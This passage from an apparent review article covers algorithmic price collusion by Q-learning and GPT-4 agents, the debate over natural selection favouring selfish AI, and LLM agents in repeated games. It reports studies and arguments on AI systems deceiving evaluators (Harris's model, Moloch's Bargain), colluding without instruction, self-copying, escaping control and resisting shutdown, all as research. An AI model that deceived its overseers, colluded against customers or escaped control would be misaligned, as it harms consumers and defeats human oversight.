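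Calvano and colleagues' results answer part of this criticism. In about half of the simulations, each program had found a best reply to the other's strategy. On average, a program lost only 0.2% by not playing its best reply. If failure to learn were the main cause of the high prices, programs without a memory should also have kept prices high, but they didn't. The main experiment therefore probably produced a mixture of true and apparent collusion.

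Findings differ on how exploration affects collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot before settling down. But research cited by *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found that *Q*-learning programs that explore enough don't collude at all. The results may differ because programs need to explore early and then stop. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a price cut.

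Customers pay the same high price whether collusion is true or only apparent, an argument that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes in favour of a broad definition of collusion. But as software improves, true collusion could become more common, whereas apparent collusion should disappear as programs get better at finding profitable price cuts.

### Slow learning and identical rivals

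A second group of objections concerns whether firms would use such programs. 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,300 years if a firm changed its prices once a day, and about 19 months if it changed them once a minute. The programs' discount factor makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.95, profits after the first 100 rounds contribute only about 0.6% of the total value of a constant stream of profits. A firm that discounted profits this heavily would have little reason to care what its program had learned after a million rounds.

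The experiment also assumed that both firms use the same program, with the same settings and possible prices, and start it at the same time. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published online in June 2026, den Boer and colleagues argue that this much coordination suggests an explicit agreement between the firms. They add that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have a reason to switch.

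Firms could avoid some of the delay by training their programs in simulations first, as Calvano and colleagues suggested. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which trained programs stopped colluding when they met new opponents. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which deep Q-networks seemed to learn to collude sooner than ordinary Q-learning programs. But when a deep Q-network played against an ordinary Q-learning program, it exploited the slower learner instead of colluding.

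These objections greatly weaken the case that firms using Q-learning would collude by accident. They don't apply equally to every kind of pricing software, and firms rarely disclose which kind they use.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must publish their prices and pricing software that learns became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied changes in the stations' margins, the difference between their prices and costs.

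The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article with the same title, describes the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

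Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of head-office support for it. They then estimated the effect of only the adoption explained by this support.

- On average, adoption raised margins by about 15%.
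- Margins rose only at stations with local competitors.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was then almost 40%.

The second and third results are the strongest evidence that the software reduced competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles punishment, although the researchers had already used faster responses to competitors as one sign of adoption.

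The study cannot show what the software learned. Stations might have used different programs that adapted to each other, or the same supplier's program might have coordinated them. The estimate also assumes that a head office's support affected margins only through the software, not through other changes the brand made at the same time. A 15% higher margin raises the price by much less than 15%. If a station keeps 8 cents of a €1.40-per-litre price, the increase is about 1 cent per litre.

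### Language models as price setters

Language models have already learned from human text, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received its costs, its own earlier notes, and the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its competitor was also a computer program.

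The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Some prices were above the monopoly level, which reduces the firms' own profits. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version also answered correctly when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

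To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round, replaced the plan in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose a price again. The average price rose by 0.039. When the inserted sentence was about undercutting, the average price fell by 0.038. The plans therefore affected the prices and were not just explanations made up afterwards.

The evidence for punishment is weaker than in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. When a rival had charged 0.10 less, agents with the first version charged only about 0.01 less in the next round, and agents with the second about 0.002 less. Undercutting would still be profitable after such mild retaliation. By the market's demand formula, a firm that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.67 for one round would gain about 0.07 and then lose only about 0.03 from the retaliation. Average responses in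 ordinary play may understate how the agents would react to a sudden large cut, but the agents might also have kept prices high to avoid a price war that would hardly have happened.

In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2, when firms use different pricing agents, and when demand varies unpredictably. So more capable models did not automatically compete more. Language models can also collude without raising prices directly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and learned to divide the market between themselves, again without communicating.

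### Who benefits from cooperation

A merchant could use such an agent in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead to collusion with other sellers, it answered no. Competition law offers customers limited protection here, because it mainly targets agreements between firms. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts.

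Firms also have little reason to replace pricing software that colludes successfully, because they judge it by their profits. Their choices can therefore select for collusion even if none of them intends it. A designer could change this by adding consumer surplus to the software's reward, but a firm that did so would usually earn less.

Mutual defection in this market is better for everyone except the firms, although research on cooperative AI often treats it as the failure to avoid. The combined benefit to firms and customers is 1.161 when both firms charge the competitive price and 1.086 when both charge 1.78. Agents that became better at cooperating with each other would make the customers worse off unless the agents' goals also included the customers' interests.

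## Does natural selection act on AI systems? The dispute since 2023

Firms that choose pricing software by its profits can select for collusion without intending to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a much broader version of this argument. He thinks competition will favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power over them, even if nobody wants such systems.

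The idea that machines could evolve to rule over people is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Many early writers on the idea assumed that evolution always leads to something better and concluded that machines had to be the next step. Hendrycks starts instead from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

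### The argument from competition

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection can therefore act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism among humans would not lead AI systems to treat humans well.
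5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with the limits companies place on their agents. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and more when nobody is watching. If it earns more, other companies have to copy it or lose business. A few developers who build altruistic systems can't prevent this, because less altruistic systems will outcompete theirs.

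The extra options are valuable only if the law is weak enough. If breaking a rule earns 10 and can lead to a fine of 100, it pays on average only when the chance of a fine is below 10%. An agent that misjudges this chance will do worse than one that always obeys. Competition therefore favours lawbreaking under some conditions, and governments can change those conditions.

Human control could also weaken gradually. In Hendrycks's scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop once they have found no mistakes for months or years. They give the agent vaguer tasks, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI systems design their successors, and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

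Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would mean a new one about every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every 2.5 seconds. Transferring knowledge from Hintze's small language model to an offspring took two or three days, a rate that would allow only 10,000 to 15,000 generations in 80 years. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or code can change much faster, but someone or something still has to test each new version.

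Nowak's rules make the premise about altruism easier to assess. Kin selection could favour AI systems that help copies of themselves, but not systems that help humans, who share none of their code. Reciprocity favours helping humans only if they can return enough. If a system loses 1 unit by helping a human and gets back only 0.5, it ends up worse off however often they meet. This describes a future in which AI systems need little from people, whereas present systems depend on people for electricity, chips and permission to run.

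The weakest step in the argument is from selection to selfishness. Selection favours systems that are selfish in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they promote their own copying, but the argument concludes that agents will have little regard for humans. That does not follow if people prefer to copy honest and obedient systems. The conclusion then depends on how far competition prevents people from acting on that preference.

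### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to support Hendrycks's prediction. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales that run from clear to marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. The table compares AI development with a clear case on four of these scales.

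| | Clear Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Accurate, with occasional random errors | Often exact, with deliberate changes by designers |
| **Inheritance** | From a small number of parents | From predecessors, competitors and published research |
| **Size of changes** | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| **Foresight** | None | Engineers can partly predict what a change will do |

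Evolution requires copying that is accurate but not perfect. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially gets about 1 in 100,000 letters wrong, and repair mechanisms then reduce the error rate at least a hundredfold. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks does not explain where the variation among AI systems will come from. It could come from copying errors or from designers, and the changes could be small or large.

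A second difference is that AI developers can borrow from each other. A company can adopt a competitor's training method within months, whereas a wolf can't acquire a useful gene from a bear. Borrowing mixes the lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection.

Borrowing between AI systems does not seem to rule out natural selection. Bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated bacteria, which is one reason resistance to antibiotics spreads so fast. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* uses this comparison to explain how AI systems might adapt quickly. It suggests that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then find the code for them. Borrowing makes it harder to treat whole models as the things that evolve, but a training method or a piece of code can still spread at the expense of others, as a gene can spread through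 many bodies.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference between natural selection and AI development. Natural selection keeps what works now and cannot plan ahead, whereas engineers can reject a design because they expect it to become dangerous. But engineers only partly understand their systems, so their foresight protects people only from the dangers they can predict.

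Godfrey-Smith's scales therefore weaken the inference from natural selection to selfish AI, but they don't show that AI will be safe. The Price equation applies to deliberate breeding as much as to selection in the wild, so the question is which traits correlate with being copied when people choose what to copy.

### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich answer by drawing on domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs. Dogs also compete to reproduce, but a dog that attacks a person usually dies or at least has no puppies, so the competition has favoured friendliness. Domestication is a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam freely and choose their own mates.

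In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and customers similarly put strong pressure on AI systems to be helpful and obedient. People most often complain that these systems are too cautious and flatter their users, which is what one would expect from this kind of breeding.

Fierce commercial competition doesn't have to change that. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, whose products can also cause disasters. An airline that neglects safety too much has crashes and then loses customers, so safety can be a competitive advantage. The comparison works best when a failure harms the buyer, so it fits poorly with pricing software, which makes money for its buyer at other people's expense.

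The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if highly intelligent systems reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour those best at surviving and eliminating competitors, and that such systems would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. The philosophers and Hendrycks disagree about whether market competition already resembles this scenario.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They call controlled breeding the "breeder" scenario and blind selection the "ecosystem" scenario.

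The three authors argue that some current methods are moving AI systems away from human control, though they don't claim that any system has already left it. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. In each step, it picks an agent from the archive, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests whether the new version has a useful and interesting new ability. Since the agents are software, an agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at improving agents.

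Boudry considers this ordinary breeding. People chose the tests, two sets of programming problems called SWE-bench and Polyglot. An agent's success on them largely determines whether it has offspring. No agent copies itself outside the system, and none can replace the tests with easier ones.

He is right that people control selection, but they no longer decide what the new variants will be. Corn breeders don't decide this either, but their plants don't design the variants, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do. The system is therefore an intermediate case, with human selection and machine-made variation. It would become an ecosystem in the paper's sense if the agents could influence the tests or obtain computing power elsewhere.

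### Many breeders

Boudry's essay also answers several objections that the PNAS paper raises against his work with Friederich. One objection is that domestication requires central control, which AI lacks. Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may select for models that hold people's attention, and criminals may select for hacking skill.

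Boudry replies that domestication was rarely under central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking of themselves as breeders, and produced many different breeds. He argues that having many selectors should likewise make AI systems less likely to all develop in the same dangerous direction. He accepts that some people will breed harmful systems, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, but he attributes such harm to the human desire for profit, not to blind evolution.

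Many breeders produce variety only if they want different things. Dog owners wanted herders, hunters and lapdogs, but nearly all sellers want higher profits and nearly all politicians want more votes, so thousands of independent choices can favor the same traits.

Batu El and James Zou tested what this pressure might do in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election and posting on social media. The models became more successful and less truthful:

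- In sales, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing.
- In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.
- On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

This happened even when the models were told to be truthful. The audiences were simulated, so real customers and voters might be harder or easier to mislead. The increases are relative to the models' earlier behaviour, so the largest percentage increase may not mean the most false statements.

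The training was controlled breeding by the definition used so far, because people decided what to reward and which versions to keep. It selected among behaviours inside one learner, but a company that replaced its model whenever a rival's model sold more would apply similar pressure to whole systems. Falsehood spread without anyone selecting for it, because the selectors measured only success and falsehood went with it.

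That supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because it shows that competition can make AI systems deceive people despite their designers' explicit instructions not to, without any self-copying in the wild. It doesn't support the prediction that such systems will want to survive or dominate, because a model can write misleading advertisements without either goal. Boudry would call this familiar human profit-seeking, and he may be right about the cause, though the cause makes little difference to the people misled.

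### Breeding for intelligence

The PNAS paper's main objection to the domestication argument is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait than animal breeders did. Farm animals were easy to control because breeders selected for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the authors' institutes. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control.

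Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any human, yet they are as easy to control as ever. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example counters a weaker claim than the one the biologists make. A chess program's intelligence applies only to the board, so playing better gives it no new way to affect its operators, just as producing more milk gives a cow no new way to affect the farmer. An agent that can write software, send messages and understand its own situation has abilities that could help it resist its operators' control. Whether it uses them that way depends on its goals, and it might do so just to finish a task.

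The contrast with farm animals is also less sharp than it first appears. People have bred dogs for tameness as well as for strength and speed, and the institute acknowledges in its summary that domestication made animals more controllable. Developers can likewise select for both intelligence and obedience, but this is difficult because they have to be able to tell when a system is obedient.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) concentrate on this difficulty in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal by its appearance and temperament, and that such tests are poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in July that this was true of all breeding until recently, and that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics, usually with good results.

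This precedent is less reassuring for AI because failures could be larger and more numerous. A badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, while an AI system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of places at once. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily.

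Some systems may also behave differently in tests than in use. Boudry argues that deception is a disadvantage for an AI system, because developers train against it and remove it from later versions. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who thinks competition has encouraged companies to develop better alignment tools, and notes that newer models score better on alignment tests. This pressure works against deception that developers notice, but its effect on deception they miss depends on whether that deception helps a system to spread.

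### Harris's model

In April 2026, Harris used a mathematical model to address this question for AI systems that design their own successors. He represents all possible programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give those successors. No program returns to an earlier design.

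There are too many possible designs for evolution to explore them all. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs. Almost all of them would crash or do nothing, but some would be AI systems able to design others.

Average fitness can fall even if people give more computing power to the better programs. Suppose each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself. Each generation then has only one design, so people have nothing to choose between, and fitness can fall towards zero.

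A program's long-term success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. If program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2, A is ahead at first. By the third generation, however, B has four descendants to A's three, and by the tenth it has 512. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A program with a lower exponent than the best available eventually loses its share of the population, however high its own fitness is.

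Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a small probability η of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants all stay the same. Under these assumptions, fitness converges to the highest value that the designs can reach.

A locked copy protects a good design permanently. Suppose η is 0.1 and a program has a fitness of 5. A tenth of its offspring are locked, and their numbers then multiply by 5 every generation. If each program instead had only a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as good as itself, the good design could be lost in any generation, and its guaranteed growth factor would be only 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, per generation. Some of Hintze's self-copying models became locked in much the same way, when a stray # sign switched off their mutations.

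High fitness is good for people only if it correlates with what they value. Harris proves that if it does, and the possible harm has a limit, the benefit converges to the level that maximum fitness would predict. Without such a limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness. For example, if one in a million of the fittest systems did 10 million times as much harm as an ordinary system does good, the average effect would be harmful.

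Deception creates a more direct problem, because people who judge systems by talking to them may reward a system for seeming capable as well as being capable. In Harris's model, fitness is then the sum of the two, and evolution selects for both.

For example, an honest system might have a capability of 10 and a fitness of 10. A deceptive one might have a capability of only 9 but gain 2 by misleading its evaluators, giving it a fitness of 11. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems would then grow 1.1-fold each generation, or about 6.7-fold (1.1²⁰) over 20 generations.

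| | At the start | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deceptive systems | 50% | 87% |
| Average fitness, as evaluators see it | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Average real capability | 9.5 | 9.1 |

The systems are getting worse while the evaluators think they are improving. A system with a capability of 10 and the same skill at deception would displace both of the others.

Catching deception could reverse this result. If evaluators detected more than one in 11 of the deceptive systems in each generation and gave them no computing power, the average fitness of deceptive systems would fall below 10. But systems that were harder to detect would then have an advantage over the rest. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for charming an evaluator, but programs can also evolve to cheat an objective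 test, as Ofria's self-copying programs did with one that measured how fast they copied.

The model leaves out much of what might happen in practice. In it, AI systems can't communicate with each other or change how they design successors in response to other systems or to people. Each program has only one parent, so the model excludes the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich consider important. Each program's fitness is also fixed, so evaluators never become better at recognising deception. Harris has shown that deception can spread among systems whose reproduction people control, but how quickly it would do so in the real industry is unknown.

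### If AI systems escaped control

The PNAS paper argues that, in an ecosystem scenario, imperfect efforts to remove dangerous systems could shape their evolution by favouring those that escape, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies of a program but only half the copies of a rare resistant variant, the variant's share of the population rises about 50-fold. If the clean-up removed 90% of the ordinary copies and the same half of the resistant ones, that share would rise only about fivefold.

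A thorough clean-up still has a large advantage, because it leaves fewer copies in which resistance can arise.

Boudry agrees that self-copying AI would be very hard to eliminate, noting that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. He expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, as with computer viruses. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet security software has kept up for decades. Parasites and predators also rarely exterminate the species they feed on.

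Boudry mentions an important exception: early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. They did so because they were more intelligent and had better tools, the same advantage that worries people about AI. He answers that escaped systems would face obedient AI systems working for humans. That is plausible as long as the obedient systems are at least as capable as the escaped ones and stay obedient.

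AI systems could also harm people without causing their extinction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a successful self-copying system would eventually take some that people need. It would not have to be especially intelligent, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. The copies would also need heritable differences, as Hintze's experiments showed, but evolution could become fast once they had them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects AI systems to inherit what their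 predecessors learned and to improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

The PNAS paper asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have reduced the risk. Boudry doubts that anyone could have known every route. Many epidemiologists had thought an influenza virus was the most likely cause of the next pandemic.

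A disagreement about what to do under uncertainty underlies this argument. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led countries to burn more fossil fuels, whose pollution killed tens of thousands of people. He accepts that a real risk of catastrophe may call for a different rule, but doubts that knowing how to build AI makes someone an expert on whether it would want anything.

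Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents into the wild. They disagree about how much more control is needed. The PNAS paper argues that people should keep absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with publishing model weights.

A ban also needs a definition of what it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

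- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It can vary these, for example by rewriting them.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or the ability to avoid detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

Under Rana and Singh's proposal, developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, and the rules would forbid agents from renting computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. Setting such rules is more practical than asking whether AI development is truly Darwinian. But an ordinary AI office assistant that remembers its users, rewrites its own notes, competes for customers and browses the web already has four of the five properties, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too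 much.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Hendrycks, Boudry and the PNAS paper all treat humans and AI systems as separate parties, one of which might control the other. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers the possibility that people and AI systems, as they come to depend on each other more, could form a single evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the combination.

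Biology has precedents in which things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of complex cells formed when one microbe began to live inside another. Single cells later formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith helped make such events a subject of research with *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Szathmáry fears a different kind of transition, in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans.

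*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that also create a new evolutionary individual, meaning a new unit of selection. Writing and computers clearly belong to the first kind. The second kind requires more than a close relationship between humans and AI. Combinations of the two would have to differ from one another, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of offspring.

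For example, parents might give each child a copy of the AI system that had learned from their family's life. If some pairings of family and AI led to more children, the family's genes and the AI system's habits would spread together. The system would then do well only if the family did, much as a gene usually benefits when the body it is in does well.

AI companies today supply the same model to millions of unrelated people and replace it within months or a few years, so a model's spread doesn't depend on how many children its users have. Human generations are also far longer than the life of a commercial model, so selection on families would be much slower than selection by companies and customers. The two could also favour different traits.

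Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual isn't automatically a single mind. A human and an AI system could reproduce as a unit while thinking separately. Forming a unit also wouldn't necessarily be good for the human. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after the animal dies, and many die earlier for the benefit of the whole.

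## Language-model agents in games and in the world, 2023 to 2026

The players in most of the earlier experiments began by acting mostly at random, so any cooperation had to come from the rewards and the other players. Language models have already learned from human text, including accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, and their makers have trained them to be helpful. A language model that cooperates might therefore be imitating people, following a habit its makers rewarded, or working out that cooperating will get it a better result.

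### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can compare these explanations by changing one feature of a game at a time. A model that works out its moves should respond when the payoffs change or another round becomes less likely, but not when someone rewords the same rules. A habit from training should persist even when it lowers the model's score, and it should vary between models from companies that train them differently. A model that imitates human writing should respond to what the situation resembles in that writing, so the wording or even the language could matter.

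*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports repeated prisoner's dilemmas played in several languages. In one set-up, GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. The language would not affect a player that considered only the payoffs. But the result doesn't prove that the model was imitating people, because it might also reason less well in some languages.

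The explanations also overlap. Textbooks explain that a player gains by defecting when a game is about to end, so a model that defects then may have worked this out or remembered it.

### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games with each other and with simple, human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They did worse in games that require coordination, such as one in which two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants.

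In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's. Most tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten hand-written programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, the researchers told the models these payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round, and asked them to explain their choice briefly. After each of a tournament's five phases, copies of high-scoring strategies replaced copies of low-scoring ones.

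The table shows how often the models cooperated. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Models | Chance of the match ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Older | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Newer | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Newer | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Newer | 75% | 2% | 96% |

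Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation shows that, with these payoffs, tit for tat can resist any invading strategy if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. The first four tournaments meet this condition, but the last falls far short of it. When a match has only a 25% chance of continuing after each round, two tit-for-tat players average 4 points each per match, while a constant defector averages 5.33 against tit for tat.

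Google's model switched to defection in the last tournament and grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 survivors played a version of tit for tat that defects on the first move. OpenAI's model cooperated even more than before and had died out by the third phase. This suggests that Google's model was responding to the rules and OpenAI's was repeating behaviour learned in training.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game instead of recalling it, because the length of each match was uncertain and the literature didn't cover games against other language models. The models' explanations often covered how long the match would last and the opponent's strategy. This is reasonable evidence, but the prompt stated the chance of the match ending, and a model could apply the textbook advice for short games without calculating anything. A stronger test is to change a model's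 written reasoning and see whether its choice changes too, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans of pricing agents.

When matches were likely to continue, the newer Google model cooperated more than the older one. This helped it against the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, where it averaged 38 points per match and the older model averaged 29. The newer model defected almost every time only when cooperation was unlikely to improve its score. These results don't support a simple rule that more capable models cooperate less.

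Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck could have affected which strategies spread. The populations were also small enough for rounding to affect the results. In the tournament with newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, which the researchers interpret as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. But rounding erased small differences in score in each phase. By their formula, a strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above average, and lost one only if it scored over 13% below.

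In a final tournament, the newer Google and OpenAI models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player, and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending each round. All three language models cooperated at least 92% of the time. They started with four copies each, and Google's model ended with six, Claude with five and OpenAI's with three.

These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but the differences between companies seem to persist. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have become more alike in how rationally they compete, while cooperation still varies by provider and model generation.

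### Ten generations of advice

Payne and Alloui-Cros copied strategies unchanged. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes instead let successful agents advise new ones, so strategies could change between generations.

The agents played a donor game. Each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the software paired them at random and made one of each pair the donor. The donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received twice that amount. A donor with 10 units who gave 5 to a recipient with 10 would have 5 left, and the recipient would have 20. This is a social dilemma, but donors could refuse to give to ungenerous recipients because they were told how the recipient had behaved before. By Nowak's rule for indirect reciprocity, cooperation can evolve in a game like this if players know each other's reputations more than half the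 time.

After each game, the better-scoring half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and showed no reliable increase among Gemini 1.5 agents. The game and the selection rule were the same for all three, so the differences came from the models.

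Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that these changes might not be due to selection. If a model made advice slightly more generous each time it turned the advice into a strategy, donations would rise in every generation even if the survivors were chosen at random. In the Price equation, the whole change would come from differences between parent and offspring rather than from differences in fitness.

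### A market that selects instructions

A control population whose survivors are chosen at random can separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment where agents competed for places in a market instead of playing against each other. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered a long arithmetic question.

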